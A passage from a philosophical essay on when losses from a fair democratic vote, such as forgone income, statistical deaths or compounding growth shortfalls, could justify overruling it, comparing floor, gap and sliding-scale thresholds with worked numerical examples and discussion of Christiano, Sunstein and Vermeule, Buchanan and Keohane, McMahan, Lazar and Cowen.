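Pairwise comparison helps explain Christiano's verdict on the legislature that takes away one innocent citizen's vote. If we added claims together, the millions of people whose decision a court would strike down might outweigh her. But when we compare each of them with her individually, none would lose as much if the law were struck down as she would if it remained in force.

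A vote on national income is different because roughly the same people stand to lose either way. If the package would raise income by 1 percent, letting the "no" stand costs each of 10 million citizens 400, and overruling it deprives each of them of an equal say. Adding up the losses multiplies both by 10 million, so the comparison is still between 400 for one person and that person's equal say in this decision. If the loss of income falls evenly, then, it makes sense to state the threshold per head. The illustrative threshold of 100 billion comes to 10,000 each. A country with ten times the population and the same incomes would reach that threshold at a total loss of a trillion.

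Adding up small losses within one person's life is much less controversial. Suppose the voters reject 30 separate reforms in a year, each worth 400 per person. Every citizen is then 12,000 worse off, which is over the threshold, although the loss from each vote was far below it. A finance minister could reduce the loss to 9,600 by imposing six of the reforms. But the threshold view doesn't specify which six, and choosing them would give her a good deal of power over decisions that were each well within the voters' rights.

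Limited aggregation seems to make the threshold far too low for deaths. Dying is so much worse than having one vote overruled that perhaps no number of overruled votes could outweigh a single death. Any decision that foreseeably led to a death, as almost every national budget does, would then not be binding.

### Deaths nobody can name

Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, apply a threshold to deaths of this kind. They start from a study suggesting that each execution in the United States prevents about eighteen murders. They don't vouch for the figure, but argue that if it is even roughly right, governments may be obliged to use the death penalty. Most deontologists accept that moral constraints can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, and Sunstein and Vermeule think saving eighteen lives for each one taken is around the point where this happens.

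An obvious objection is that a state that executes someone kills her, while a state that abolishes the death penalty only fails to prevent some murders. They reply that a government always has some criminal justice policy, so it cannot neutrally do nothing. They suspect that people resist the conclusion because the murder victims are "statistical people", whom nobody can identify in advance, whereas the prisoner has a face and a history. Police may kill a hostage-taker to save hostages, and they suggest that this case may differ only because the hostages are more vivid than the murder victims.

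In *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, Steiker (2005) calls the deterrence studies "highly suspect" and denies that better ones would settle the question. Executions are purposeful killings and, in her view, unjust punishments, so failing to deter a murder isn't morally equivalent to executing someone. She also thinks accepting a threshold doesn't require supporting the death penalty. *Killing in Good Conscience* objects that the argument would also justify other injustices by the state. These replies are weaker as defences of democratic decisions, because overruling a vote against a hospital programme doesn't involve executing anyone.

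In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, Lee makes an objection that applies directly to ordinary policy. He agrees with Sunstein and Vermeule that governments can't excuse a failure to act by distinguishing it from action, and that they owe their citizens protection. But he thinks their argument proves too much. After Congress repealed federal speed limits in 1995, many states raised theirs, and one study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. Lee says that Sunstein and Vermeule seem committed to the view that the federal government killed those people, and that even an absurdly low speed limit might be obligatory.

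Sunstein and Vermeule are right that a death is just as serious when nobody could have predicted who would die. But in the speed limit case, unlike theirs, most of the people who bore the extra risk also got faster journeys in return, and people accept small risks of death for smaller conveniences every day. A fair vote is a reasonable way to make that trade together.

Their figure of eighteen is also a ratio of murders to executions, which doesn't transfer easily to votes. If any vote that caused more than eighteen deaths stopped being binding, large countries could hardly make a binding decision about roads, alcohol or air pollution, while small countries could take the same risks per person and stay below the limit. This is another reason to count deaths per head. The deaths the study attributed to the repeal come to about 45 a year for every 10 million Americans, or an extra annual risk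 of roughly 1 in 225,000 for each person.

### Two rejected policies

Suppose the invented democracy votes down two proposals. A health programme would have prevented 500 deaths a year, spread thinly across the population, and an economic reform would have raised everyone's income by 1 percent. Both figures are net of the policies' costs.

If we compare people after the fact, the health vote looks far worse. It leaves 500 people dead, while nobody loses more than about 400 a year from the other vote. On limited aggregation, these income losses could not outweigh even one death, however many people bore them. Before the fact, though, each citizen faces an extra 1 in 20,000 risk of dying each year (500 deaths among 10 million people). Many people would pay something to avoid a risk of that size, but not everything they have.

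Economists use such choices to estimate the "value of a statistical life". If each of 20,000 people would pay 400 to remove a 1 in 20,000 risk, together they would pay 8 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, 500 deaths come to 4 billion, the same as the loss of 1 percent of income. If each person would pay 800, the health vote is twice as bad as the other one. In either case, both losses are far below 100 billion, so both votes bind.

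If each life is valued at 8 million, 12,500 extra deaths a year would reach 100 billion on their own. A country of this size might normally have about 90,000 deaths a year, so deaths would rise by about 14 percent, close to the rise England and Wales recorded in 2020, the first year of COVID-19. The match is a coincidence, but it suggests that we can count statistical deaths in full without treating every vote on hospitals as a catastrophe.

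The health vote also forgoes a gain, in the sense that the 500 deaths were already happening every year and the voters made nothing worse. That seems a poor reason to leave the deaths out of *L*, because the people who die are losing something they need.

The verdict changes if all 500 deaths occur among 5,000 people with the same rare disease. Each of them has a 1 in 10 chance of dying within the year, while the voters who rejected the programme mostly ran no risk themselves. The total is still worth 4 billion, so the vote would be binding under a threshold on the total. But it would be hard to tell the patients that they had accepted a reasonable risk along with everyone else. If the treatment would have cost other citizens 40 a year each, a health minister who paid for it anyway would do the majority a fairly small wrong. She could also argue that treatment belongs in the guaranteed minimum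 that Christiano thinks no majority may withhold, an argument she could not make for imposing the economic reform.

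## Should the threshold be absolute or relative?

Suppose two countries each vote for policies that leave them 28.6 percent worse off than they could have been. Country A is rich and remains comfortable, while country C is poor and remains hungry. It would be odd if the two votes had the same authority just because the percentages match, but also odd if being rich gave people a greater right to choose badly.

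Someone who asks whether a threshold should be "absolute" or "relative" could have several choices in mind. In terms of *D* (outcomes under the vote), *B* (outcomes under the best feasible alternative) and *L* (the difference), a vote might lose its authority:

- on a floor, when *D* is below a fixed level, whatever the alternatives would achieve;
- on a fixed-gap threshold, when *L* is more than a fixed amount, such as the 100 billion in the invented democracy;
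- on a proportional-gap threshold, when *L* is more than a fixed share of *B*;
- on a combined test, when *D* is below a floor and *L* is also large.

Whether to use a sliding scale is a separate choice, because the threshold can rise with the seriousness of the wrong whether one measures the loss in absolute or relative terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a sliding scale with a "fixed" threshold, which stays the same however serious the wrong is. A proportional gap of 25 percent is relative to *B*, but it is still fixed if it applies equally to overruling a tariff and to cancelling an election.

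### Two countries

On a hypothetical index of average living standards, a score below 25 means that people in a country generally can't count on having enough food or basic medical care.

| | Country A | Country C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome under the vote (*D*) | 100 | 20 |
| Best feasible alternative (*B*) | 140 | 28 |
| Outcome loss (*L*) | 40 | 8 |
| Loss as a share of *B* | 28.6% | 28.6% |
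| Floor of 25 | binds | does not bind |
| Fixed gap of 30 | does not bind | binds |
| Proportional gap of 25% | does not bind | does not bind |
| Floor of 25 and proportional gap of 25% | binds | does not bind |

The fixed gap gives the worst result here, because it releases citizens of the comfortable country from their vote but not citizens of the hungry one. Country C could never cross a fixed gap of 30, because its best alternative scores only 28. Its citizens would be bound by the vote even if the chosen policy starved everyone.

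The proportional gap avoids this, but it treats the two countries alike. That is defensible if, as before, every doubling of living standards adds the same amount to well-being. A rise from 20 to 28 then adds as much as a rise from 100 to 140, about 0.49 of what a doubling would add. On this assumption, a proportional gap in living standards amounts to a fixed gap in well-being, so the choice between "absolute" and "relative" depends partly on the units. But many people would say that going hungry is worse, compared with missing out on luxuries, than this assumption implies, and that country C's loss is therefore larger than country A's.

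A floor has the opposite problem, because it ignores alternatives. Country A could reject a policy that would raise its score to 1,000, and the vote would bind. If nothing could raise country C's score above 20, its vote would lose its authority even though the voters had chosen the best policy available. It is hard to see what its citizens would gain from being released from the decision.

### When the alternatives improve

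Any gap threshold allows a democracy to lose authority without getting worse. Suppose that in country A, *D* is 100 and *B*, the score of the best alternative, is initially 110. The shortfall is 9 percent, which is within a proportional gap of 25 percent. Over the next few years, better AI systems design better policies, and *B* rises to 140. The voters choose as they did before, so *D* stays at 100, but the shortfall is now 29 percent. It crossed the threshold when *B* passed 133.

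The country could even lose authority while its living standards improved. If *D* rose from 100 to 120 and *B* from 110 to 170, living standards would be 20 percent higher, but the shortfall would again be 29 percent.

On a gap threshold, a democracy can lose authority just because somebody has found a better policy. This seems wrong if authority comes from how citizens treat each other, since they have the same votes as before, nobody has become poorer, and nobody has shown anyone less respect. A society with clever advisers would also have less authority to govern itself than an equally well-off society with mediocre ones.

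Still, a rising benchmark should sometimes matter. Before 1955, no government could offer children a licensed polio vaccine. A country that later voted to refuse the vaccine would have left its children no worse off than earlier generations, but it would have had to justify choosing paralysis and death that it could now prevent. The case for a rising benchmark is much less plausible when a policy would only make comfortable people richer, which suggests that falling short of the benchmark should count mainly when people lack something they need.

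### Thresholds as functions

In *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), the legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina try to add moral constraints to cost-benefit analysis. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an act is acceptable if its benefits exceed its costs. Zamir and Medina also require the benefits to be large enough to override a moral constraint.

Let *G* be the good an act would do, *H* the harm it would do, and *K* the weight of the constraint against it. Tippit (2014), in *Modeling exogenous moral norms*, reports three of their functions. On each, the act is permissible if the result is positive:

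- additive: *G* − (*H* + *K*)
- multiplicative: *G* − *K* × *H*
- combined: *G* − *K*₂ × *H* − *K*₁

If *K*₁ is 0 and *K*₂ is 1, the combined function is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If either number is enormous, the constraint becomes practically absolute. A threshold deontologist would pick values in between.

The additive function sets a minimum difference between the good and the harm, and the multiplicative function sets a minimum ratio. Two cases can have the same difference but different ratios. Killing 1 person to save 2 and killing 99 to save 100 both save one life on balance, but the ratio of lives saved to lives ended is 2 in the first case and about 1.01 in the second.

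Most people seem to care about the ratio of people saved to people killed. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond killing one to save five*, 2023) asked 110 participants whether someone should carry out plans to save people from a terrorist attack by killing bystanders. Only 27 percent favoured killing 99 to save 100, compared with 48 percent for killing 1 to save 2 and 80 percent for killing 1 to save 100. In another experiment, they kept the ratio at 2. Support was 49 percent for killing 1 to save 2, 48 percent for killing 10 to save 20, and 59 percent for killing 100 to save 200. These differences were not statistically significant, but the researchers acknowledge that the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

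This is not evidence for a proportional gap, because the participants compared an act's benefits with its harms, whereas a proportional gap compares the loss with everything the best alternative would achieve. At most, the results support measuring losses per head, since a larger population increases the number of people wronged and the loss recovered in the same proportion. The experiments didn't vary how well off the people were, so we can't infer from them whether a loss of 8 out of 28 matters as much as a loss of 40 out of 140.

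The multiplicative function also has a flaw that matters more for democracy than for killing. If an act does no harm, *H* is zero, and the constraint disappears however large *K* is. An official who overrules a vote may well do no other harm, so a purely multiplicative function would let her overrule it for any gain, however small. To avoid this, *K*₁ has to represent the wrong of setting people's votes aside, while *K*₂ gives extra weight to harms such as unrest.

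Suppose a decree would recover 60 billion and cause unrest that costs 10 billion. If *K*₂ is 2 and there is no *K*₁, the result is 60 − (2 × 10) = 40, and the minister may issue the decree. If *K*₁ is instead 50, the result is −10, and she may not issue it.

In *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, Wonnell (2011) questions whether functions like these are the right way to think about moral limits. Our moral judgments contain sudden jumps, and following a rule doesn't feel like solving an equation. Someone who keeps a promise because she made it isn't checking whether the benefits of breaking it exceed *K*.

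Wonnell is especially doubtful about fixed ratios. We might think one may kill ten innocent people only to save ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The same ratio would forbid dropping an atomic bomb that killed 10 million innocent people but saved the entire human race of 7 billion, since that is only 700 to 1. Wonnell thinks these are separate moral issues and no linear solution will fit both.

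The combined function can fit both cases. If *K*₁ is 5,000 lives and *K*₂ is 500, it takes about 10,000 lives to justify killing ten people and about 5 billion to justify killing 10 million. But the only reason to choose these numbers is that they give the desired answers. Someone with different intuitions could choose different numbers, and a third case might not fit either set.

Wonnell concludes that a deontology with thresholds is open to political abuse because people have so much room to decide which acts the constraints cover and when the constraints give way. In the decree example, a minister who wanted a different answer would only have to argue that *K*₁ was 35, not 50. The result would then be 5, and she could go ahead. Because nobody can observe *K*₁, it would be hard to prove her wrong.

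### Standards for international institutions

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) ask when bodies such as the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council have a right to rule. They use both a floor and a gap, without stating either as a formula.

Buchanan and Keohane's "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" uses both an absolute floor and a relative test. The floor, "minimal moral acceptability", requires that an institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include rights to physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery. Under the relative test, "comparative benefit", an institution's legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would provide "significantly greater benefits" without excessive transition costs. Legitimacy doesn't require the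 best possible performance, they argue, partly because stability is valuable too. They also expect institutions to have integrity, which means roughly living up to their own procedures and goals. One of their examples of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, in which more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

Two details of the gap test would improve any measure of *B*. First, the alternative must itself meet the floor. If experts could raise country A's score to 140 only by using forced labour, their policy wouldn't count. Second, the test takes account of losses from switching policies. If switching would use up 15 of the 40 points that country A stands to gain, the real alternative is 125 and the shortfall is 20 percent, so the vote binds.

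Buchanan and Keohane set a floor on what an institution does, not on how well people fare. They warn against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty to provide something merely because it could. On their standard, an international body doesn't become illegitimate just because people are poor. A national government would find it harder to say the same about its own citizens, because most people would think it had failed in a duty if it could feed them and didn't.

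On their view, an institution is in doubt if it fails either test, whereas the combined test releases citizens only if a vote fails both. By analogy, country A's vote would be in doubt because of the gap alone. But they have a reason to be stricter, since they say that the justification for global institutions is primarily, if not exclusively, instrumental, and that nothing at the global level can give everyone an equal say. Keohane later adapted the standards to situations that lack "both strong government and genuine democratic publics". A fair vote has something in its favour besides its results, so a better alternative shouldn't be enough to release citizens from it.

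Losing legitimacy also has different consequences for a state than for a global institution. Buchanan and Keohane note that philosophers usually take a state's legitimacy to include an obligation to comply with all its rules, but think this is too much to claim for global institutions. An institution without a strong claim to obedience can lose its legitimacy without releasing anyone from much obligation.

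In extreme cases, they come closer to a combined test themselves. They treat their criteria as presumptions. An institution that failed one or two of them might still be legitimate, they allow, if no alternative were feasible, life without the institution would be grim enough, and it had the resources and will to correct the problem. They also seem to give the floor priority. An institution that abuses human rights can't make up for it by gradually liberalising trade.

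Buchanan and Keohane also recognize that outsiders may know too little to apply a gap test. The test requires knowing how well the institution works and what the alternatives would achieve, and the institution may be the only one with that information. They suggest treating a persistent refusal to provide it as a sign of illegitimacy in its own right, since outsiders can more easily tell that the institution is hiding evidence than what the evidence would show.

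Tippit describes a model by the economist Matthew Rabin that makes this seem wise. In the model, some people weigh the probable harm of an act against their own benefit, while others ignore the harm unless its probability exceeds a limit. When people can influence their own beliefs, those with the limit are more likely to cause harm, presumably because once they believe the probability is safely below the limit, they have a reason to stop investigating. A government that likes the policy the voters chose has a similar reason never to study the alternatives. Unless someone estimates *B*, nobody can show that the vote has crossed a gap threshold. A floor is harder to evade in this way, because people can tell when they are hungry without a study of the alternatives.

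### Does the combined test work?

The combined test has two conditions, like Estlund's competence gap proviso, but it replaces incompetence with low outcomes. Under this test, country A's vote binds because its people are comfortable, but country C's does not, because its people are hungry and a feasible policy would help them considerably. If no such policy existed, country C's vote would bind too.

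The test also makes disputed forecasts matter less often. Citizens of country A can disagree about whether *B* is 110 or 140 and still agree about whether to comply. In country C the forecasts still matter, because estimates of *B* between 26 and 30 would put the shortfall between 23 and 33 percent, on both sides of the threshold.

However, it only partly solves the problem of the rising benchmark. Suppose country C's best alternative scored 21, so its vote fell short by about 5 percent. When *B* rises to 28, the vote loses authority although *D* hasn't changed, just as country A's would on a simple gap test. That might be acceptable, since the new policy would feed people, as the polio vaccine saved children. But the vote also loses authority if a country scores 24 and *B* rises from 30 to 40, even though most of that improvement would be well above the level at which people go hungry.

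It would be better to count only the part of the loss that lies below the floor. For a country below a floor of *F*, this is

min(*B*, *F*) − *D*

where min(*B*, *F*) is whichever of the two is smaller. With a floor of 25, the countable loss is 5 for country C and 1 for the country that scores 24. Country A is above the floor, so its countable loss is zero. The threshold might be 3, in which case only country C's vote fails to bind. If *B* then rose from 28 to 280, country C's countable loss would still be 5, because the additional gains would not meet the needs that the floor protects. There would also be no sudden change at the floor itself, since the countable loss shrinks to nothing as *D* approaches 25. Zamir and Medina's framework has room for this idea, because they let a threshold function determine which kinds of benefits and costs count.

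Under this version, country A can still turn down any gain, however large. Whether that is a serious objection depends on how well-being is distributed within the country. Suppose the average score is 100, but 5 percent of people score 15 and the rejected policy would have raised them to 40. The floor should therefore apply to groups as well as to the country as a whole, as Christiano's minimum outcome standard does for persistent minorities. With that change, the vote would not bind on the measures this group needs, and small gains to the comfortable majority could not add up to outweigh hunger. Matthew Liao has helped develop a version of limited aggregation with a similar structure, which uses a non-relative threshold to separate claims that other versions compare with each other.

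Once everyone is above the floor, the gains that country A turns down are mostly comforts, and it seems right that voters can decline those, even foolishly. The hardest cases will be about what counts as a need. Mittiga's safety needs are one possible floor, but people could reasonably add schooling or treatment for painful but nonfatal diseases. A high floor would bring back much of the rising benchmark problem, since new inventions would keep revealing needs that a country had failed to meet.

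A more troubling objection is that any test with a floor makes the authority of votes more fragile in poor countries than in rich ones. Colonial governments claimed that they could do more for poor people than those people could do for themselves. One reply is that poor citizens have more at stake, and that holding them to a vote that leaves them hungry hardly respects them. Even if a vote loses its authority, outsiders gain no right to take over. But colonial history is a good reason to be sceptical of anyone who says that a much better alternative is feasible, especially if they would run it.

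### Overruling a tariff or suspending elections

So far the threshold has depended only on the loss, but it should also depend on what someone proposes to do about it. Overruling one vote on tariffs deprives citizens of an equal say in one decision, and they can still punish the minister responsible at the next election. Suspending elections deprives them of a say in every decision and of the means to get it back. It may also make outcomes worse later, if Sen is right that elections help prevent famines.

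A sliding scale captures this difference. Suppose that in the invented democracy only a loss of at least 20 billion justifies overruling a tariff, and that suspending elections for four years is 50 times as serious a wrong. If the threshold rises in proportion to the wrong, suspending elections requires a loss of 1,000 billion, or two and a half times the country's annual income. No economic policy could cause a loss that large in a single year.

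This seems about right for economic losses but may be too strict for deaths. With each life valued at 8 million, 1,000 billion corresponds to 125,000 deaths, so the scale would forbid suspending elections even to save 100,000 people, or 1 percent of the population. Refusing to do that seems fanatical. Wonnell's doubts about linear rules apply here. Even if suspending elections is 50 times as serious as overruling a tariff, it doesn't follow that it should take 50 times as many lives to justify it. The threshold should probably rise steeply for small wrongs and then flatten out for more serious ones.

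In practice, a government usually has milder options. During an epidemic, it could postpone an election for two months and name the new date in advance. If that is twice as serious as overruling a tariff, a proportional scale requires a loss of 40 billion, or 5,000 deaths, to justify it. An official who wants to suspend elections indefinitely should have to show what this would achieve that a postponement would not. Suppose a famine threatens 100,000 people, and overruling a tariff on grain would save 95,000 of them. Suspending elections as well could save at most another 5,000, so the official can't cite all 100,000 lives to justify the suspension.

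A sliding scale also lets a minister take power from voters in small steps. If she overruled 50 votes one at a time, each of which would have cost slightly more than 20 billion, she would never have to meet the threshold for suspending elections, even though voters would have little left to decide. To prevent this, the threshold could rise each time she overruled a vote, for example from a loss of 20 billion for the first to 40 billion for the second and 60 billion for the third. It would reset only after voters had had a chance to remove her.

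## Do lasting losses cross the threshold sooner than one-time sacrifices?

Voters can do great damage through many small mistakes, just as a minister could take over a country by overruling many small votes. The formula *L* < *T* leaves open whether to add those mistakes together. A loss of 4 billion from one vote is far below a threshold of 100 billion, but a country that votes the same way every year for 25 years loses 100 billion in all.

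### Three kinds of loss

Suppose the invented democracy starts with an income of 400 billion, and its population stays at 10 million. In a one-time sacrifice, the voters give up 10 percent of one year's income, or 40 billion, and the next year income is back where it would have been. In a persistent gap, income is 1 percent, or 4 billion, lower every year than it could be.

The gap compounds if the AI system's package would have raised annual growth from 2 percent to 3 percent. Rejecting it also costs about 4 billion in the first year, but each year's lower income becomes the base for the next year's growth. After *t* years, income is (1.02/1.03)ᵗ of what it would have been with the package. The table shows the results in rounded billions, and its last column is the running total of the yearly percentage shortfalls.

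| Year | Income under the votes | Income under the package | Shortfall | Shortfall in percent | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 408 | 412 | 4 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 5 | 442 | 464 | 22 | 4.8% | 14% |
| 11 | 497 | 554 | 56 | 10.2% | 62% |
| 17 | 560 | 661 | 101 | 15.3% | 141% |
| 30 | 725 | 971 | 246 | 25.4% | 412% |
| 71 | 1,632 | 3,262 | 1,630 | 50.0% | 2,002% |

The compounding gap leaves income 10 percent below the alternative after about 11 years and 50 percent below it after about 71. The total loss passes 10 percent of a year's income, the size of the one-time sacrifice, in year five, although the loss in each year so far has been less than half that amount.

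When a lasting loss crosses the threshold depends on the kind of threshold. With a fixed gap of 100 billion in any one year, the vote stops binding in year 17. With a proportional gap of 25 percent, it stops binding in year 30. If the threshold applies to the running total of losses and is set at 25 percent of the starting annual income, or 100 billion, the vote stops binding in year seven. A floor would never release anyone, because the country keeps getting richer and has four times its original income by year 71.

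The total loss from the persistent gap equals the one-time sacrifice after ten years and reaches 100 billion after 25. If losses are measured one year at a time, the gap never crosses the threshold, because no year is worse than the first.

### How much should the future count?

A running total counts a loss in 50 years the same as a loss today, so any constant loss eventually passes any finite threshold. A gap of 0.1 percent, or 400 million a year, reaches 100 billion in 250 years, and a tariff on teapots that costs a million a year gets there in 100,000. Every imperfect policy would eventually stop being binding, and an old democracy would have less authority than a young one that made the same mistakes. That can't be right. The people who bore the early losses also wouldn't be the people whom the threshold eventually released.

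Economists usually avoid infinite totals by discounting. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a loss next year counts for 1/1.04 as much as the same loss today, a loss the year after for 1/1.04², and so on. If income is flat, a permanent loss of 0.4 percent a year is then worth

0.004 / 0.04 = 0.10

of a year's income, the same as the one-time sacrifice. The persistent gap of 1 percent is worth 0.25 of a year's income, or exactly 100 billion, so it would have to last forever to reach the threshold.

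Discounting can also make future disasters count for almost nothing. According to the Cato Institute's review of *Stubborn Attachments*, a book by the economist Tyler Cowen, one life today is worth about 39 billion lives 500 years from now at a discount rate of 5 percent. At the same rate, if a vote would kill 100,000 people 200 years from now, their deaths count as about six deaths today. Cowen, summarising the book for Cato Unbound (2019), argues that large gains and losses shouldn't matter less just because they are far in the future, although he accepts discounting for financial flows.

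A better reason to count lasting losses at less than their full length is that something may end them. If a loss has a 4 percent chance each year of stopping for good, its expected total is the same as with a 4 percent discount rate. This reasoning doesn't imply that people in the future matter less, and it doesn't discount a loss that nobody will be able to stop.

The total loss of well-being from the compounding gap still overtakes the one-time sacrifice in year five, even though people in a growing economy will be richer later, when each unit of income matters less to them. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, as in the earlier examples, a shortfall of 10 percent is equally bad at any income. The yearly loss then grows in proportion to time. It is twice as large in year 20 as in year 10, and by year 71 it equals the well-being that a doubling of income adds.

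Suppose instead that the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer, so that an extra 1 percent of income is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The yearly loss of well-being then peaks after about 41 years and shrinks towards zero. Even without discounting, the total loss over all time is finite, but it is about 150 times the one-time sacrifice. The growing wealth of the people who bear the compounding gap therefore isn't enough, alone, to make it the smaller loss.

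### One vote at a time

Perhaps the losses shouldn't be added up. Democratic authority belongs to particular decisions, and a fair vote that costs 4 billion is well within the voters' rights whether or not they cast a similar vote last year. If each vote is judged separately, a persistent gap never crosses the threshold.

Threshold deontologists have met this problem elsewhere. In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply to critics of the view that one may act against a person who is almost certainly not innocent. The critics object that acting against X and acting against Y may each be permissible even though the chance that at least one of them is innocent is too high. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch answer that moral constraints protect individual people, not sums of people. This is a good answer when X and Y are different people, but a persistent gap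 costs the same citizens 400 each every year, so each of them has lost 10,000 after 25 years.

Derek Parfit, quoted in the blog post *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), argues that ignoring small losses can leave everyone worse off. Suppose we should always give one person another year of life instead of giving any number of other people another minute. If a community of just over a million people did this once for each member, everyone would gain a year, or about half a million minutes, but miss out on a million separate minutes. Everyone would end up with about a year less than they could have had.

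In the comments, the philosopher Doug Portmore objects that a series of acts can be wrong even if no single act in it is. It would be wrong to give him fifty doses of Tylenol in fifty minutes, but fine to give him one. The blogger replies that the doses interact, whereas each of Parfit's choices has the same effect whatever happens in the others. The votes in a persistent gap are like Parfit's choices because this year's 4 billion doesn't depend on last year's.

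This shows that the voters are making a mistake every year, which the example already assumed, but not that the mistake releases anyone from their decision. If authority includes a right to be wrong about 4 billion, voters presumably still have that right the following year.

The compounding gap is different because a single vote can do permanent damage. Suppose voters reject the package this year and adopt it next year. Income then grows at 3 percent a year, but from a lower base, so it stays about 1 percent below what it would have been if they had adopted the package this year. If we count each year's loss as a share of that year's income and discount at 4 percent, one rejection costs 24 percent of a year's income, or about 97 billion. At 3 percent, it costs about 129 billion. The loss is just below the threshold at the 4 percent discount rate and well above it at 3 percent, and it would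 be strange if the authority of a fair vote depended on such a technical choice.

The size of this loss also depends on whether economies catch up. If the country made up a tenth of the remaining shortfall every year after adopting the package, one year's delay would cost only about 28 billion.

It seems fair to count against each vote the losses it makes unavoidable, including much later ones, but not the losses that future votes could still prevent, because those depend on decisions nobody has made yet. The table compares this method with two other ways of counting. The figures are in billions, with a discount rate of 4 percent and no catching up.

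| | Loss in the first year | Loss that one vote makes unavoidable | Loss within 30 years if the votes never change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-time sacrifice | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Persistent gap | 4 | 4 | 69 |
| Compounding gap | 4 | 97 | 782 |

The one-time sacrifice is the worst of the three in the first year and the least bad over 30 years. In the middle column, the persistent gap is a tenth as bad as the sacrifice, and the compounding gap is more than twice as bad.

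### Losses already suffered

Suppose that rejecting the package has already cost the country 99 billion over the years, and this year's vote will cost another 2 billion. The voters may seem to have used up the amount of loss they are allowed to cause.

McMahan (2015) discusses a similar puzzle about war in *Proportionality and Time*. He imagines a just cause that is worth killing 1,000 innocent people as a side effect, but no more. The army has killed 1,000 without winning, but now has reliable evidence that it could win while killing only 500 more. On the Quota View, it has reached its limit and must stop, even if winning would kill just one more person. On the Prospective View, the earlier deaths don't count against continuing, and the army may go on because its cause is still worth 500 lives. McMahan finds the Quota View intuitively appealing but rejects it. He thinks past losses normally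 matter only as evidence about what will happen next.

This seems right for votes too. If a minister overrules this year's vote, she recovers 2 billion but none of the 99 billion. It would be odd if voters could lose their authority over a 2 billion mistake when voters in a country with a cleaner record could make the same mistake and keep theirs. Many of the earlier voters may also have died, and it is hard to see why 20-year-olds should have less say because their grandparents voted badly.

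As a possible exception, McMahan allows that achieving a goal might partly redeem the sacrifices people have already made for it. If this counts in politics, it probably helps the majority. Voters who have given up income for years to keep fishing towns alive could say that abandoning the towns now would waste their sacrifice. The minister has no similar argument, because adopting the package now wouldn't give the earlier losses a purpose.

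Some philosophers deny that past losses matter only as evidence. Following Victor Tadros, Uzan (2020) distinguishes four positions on sunk costs in war, including the "Discount View", which Seth Lazar defends in *Moral Sunk Costs*. Lazar imagines a trolley heading for five people. Pulling a lever may stop it harmlessly, or may send it round a loop, where it kills one person and then heads for the five again. The Quota View forbids a second pull after one death, even if it would almost certainly work. The Prospective View permits pulling again at the same odds, however many people have died on the loop. On Lazar's view, the reasons to save the five get weaker with each failure but never disappear. Their lives are as valuable as before, but they have already had a fair chance, and other people have borne a great deal for their sake.

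Seth Lazar thinks the puzzle also arises in environmental regulation, public health and taxation. Citizens who wanted the package might say that they have lost out by deferring to the majority twenty times, and that they owe it a little less deference each time. On this view, the threshold *T* might fall from 100 billion to 90 billion.

But an equal say differs from a chance of rescue, because someone who had a vote last year still has a full claim to one this year. Lazar also thinks past losses stop being relevant when new people replace those who benefited from them, as often happens in long-term policy, and he doubts that the discount is steep. So at most, past losses lower the threshold slightly for voters who keep making the same mistake within a few years.

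### A long train of abuses

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that persistence matters. He was answering the worry that a right to resist rulers would lead to constant rebellion. He thought people would put up with "great mistakes" and "many wrong and inconvenient laws", and would rise up only when "a long train of abuses", all tending the same way, made the rulers' design visible to them. For Locke, repetition is evidence of intent, because a series of bad laws tending the same way is probably not an accident, as a single one might be.

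Voters who keep rejecting the package have no design against themselves, so repeated rejection can't show that the electorate has betrayed itself. It could show a design if the majority were profiting at the expense of an entrenched minority, and it could show incompetence, which matters on Estlund's view. Locke also held that when a government forfeits its power, the power returns to the people, who may then set up a new legislature, but in a democracy these are the same people who voted against the package.

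Locke also says that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it, because otherwise they could "expect relief when it is too late". If a single vote will do permanent damage, there is a similar case for acting before the damage occurs.

Rawls thinks the duration of an injustice matters as well as its severity. Other things equal, he thinks two minorities have an equally good case for civil disobedience if they have suffered equally severe injustices for equally long and ordinary political appeals have failed them both. In defining civil disobedience, he adds that persistent and deliberate violations of basic principles leave people to choose between submission and resistance.

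Both remarks are about injustice to particular groups, whose burdens are supposed to even out in the long run. Slower growth that affects everyone equally creates no unequal burdens to even out, however long it lasts.

Cowen makes a stronger case for worrying about the compounding gap. He writes in Cato Unbound that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standards of Mexico. Two extra points of growth a year would make income triple what it would otherwise have been in 55.5 years. In the invented democracy, 120 years of rejecting the package would leave income at about 31 percent of what it could have been. Cowen thinks nearly everyone is better off in a much richer society, and that wealth also brings creativity, discovery and kinder workplaces. He complains that Rawls was suspicious of growth,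 fearing that a high savings rate would hurt the first generation and entertaining John Stuart Mill's idea of an economy that stops growing.

This gives voters an excellent reason to choose growth, but it has several gaps as an argument for overruling them, and most of these come from Cowen's own views. He treats some human rights as absolute limits on the pursuit of growth, without saying which ones. If the right to an equal vote is among them, no growth rate could justify overriding it. He also thinks economists know fairly well which policies harm growth but are much less sure which ones increase it. In a deliberately simplified example, the best available plan for maximising growth has a 2 percent chance of being right and its rivals have 1 percent each, so an official who overruled a vote to follow that plan would probably be wrong.

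Cowen's main advice for the distant future is to invest in good institutions, because they are likely to help in many possible futures. Routinely setting votes aside could damage the institutions that growth depends on. He says the weakest point of his book is the fear that progress is "mean-reverting", so that improvements turn out to be temporary. If that fear is correct, the gap will eventually stop compounding.

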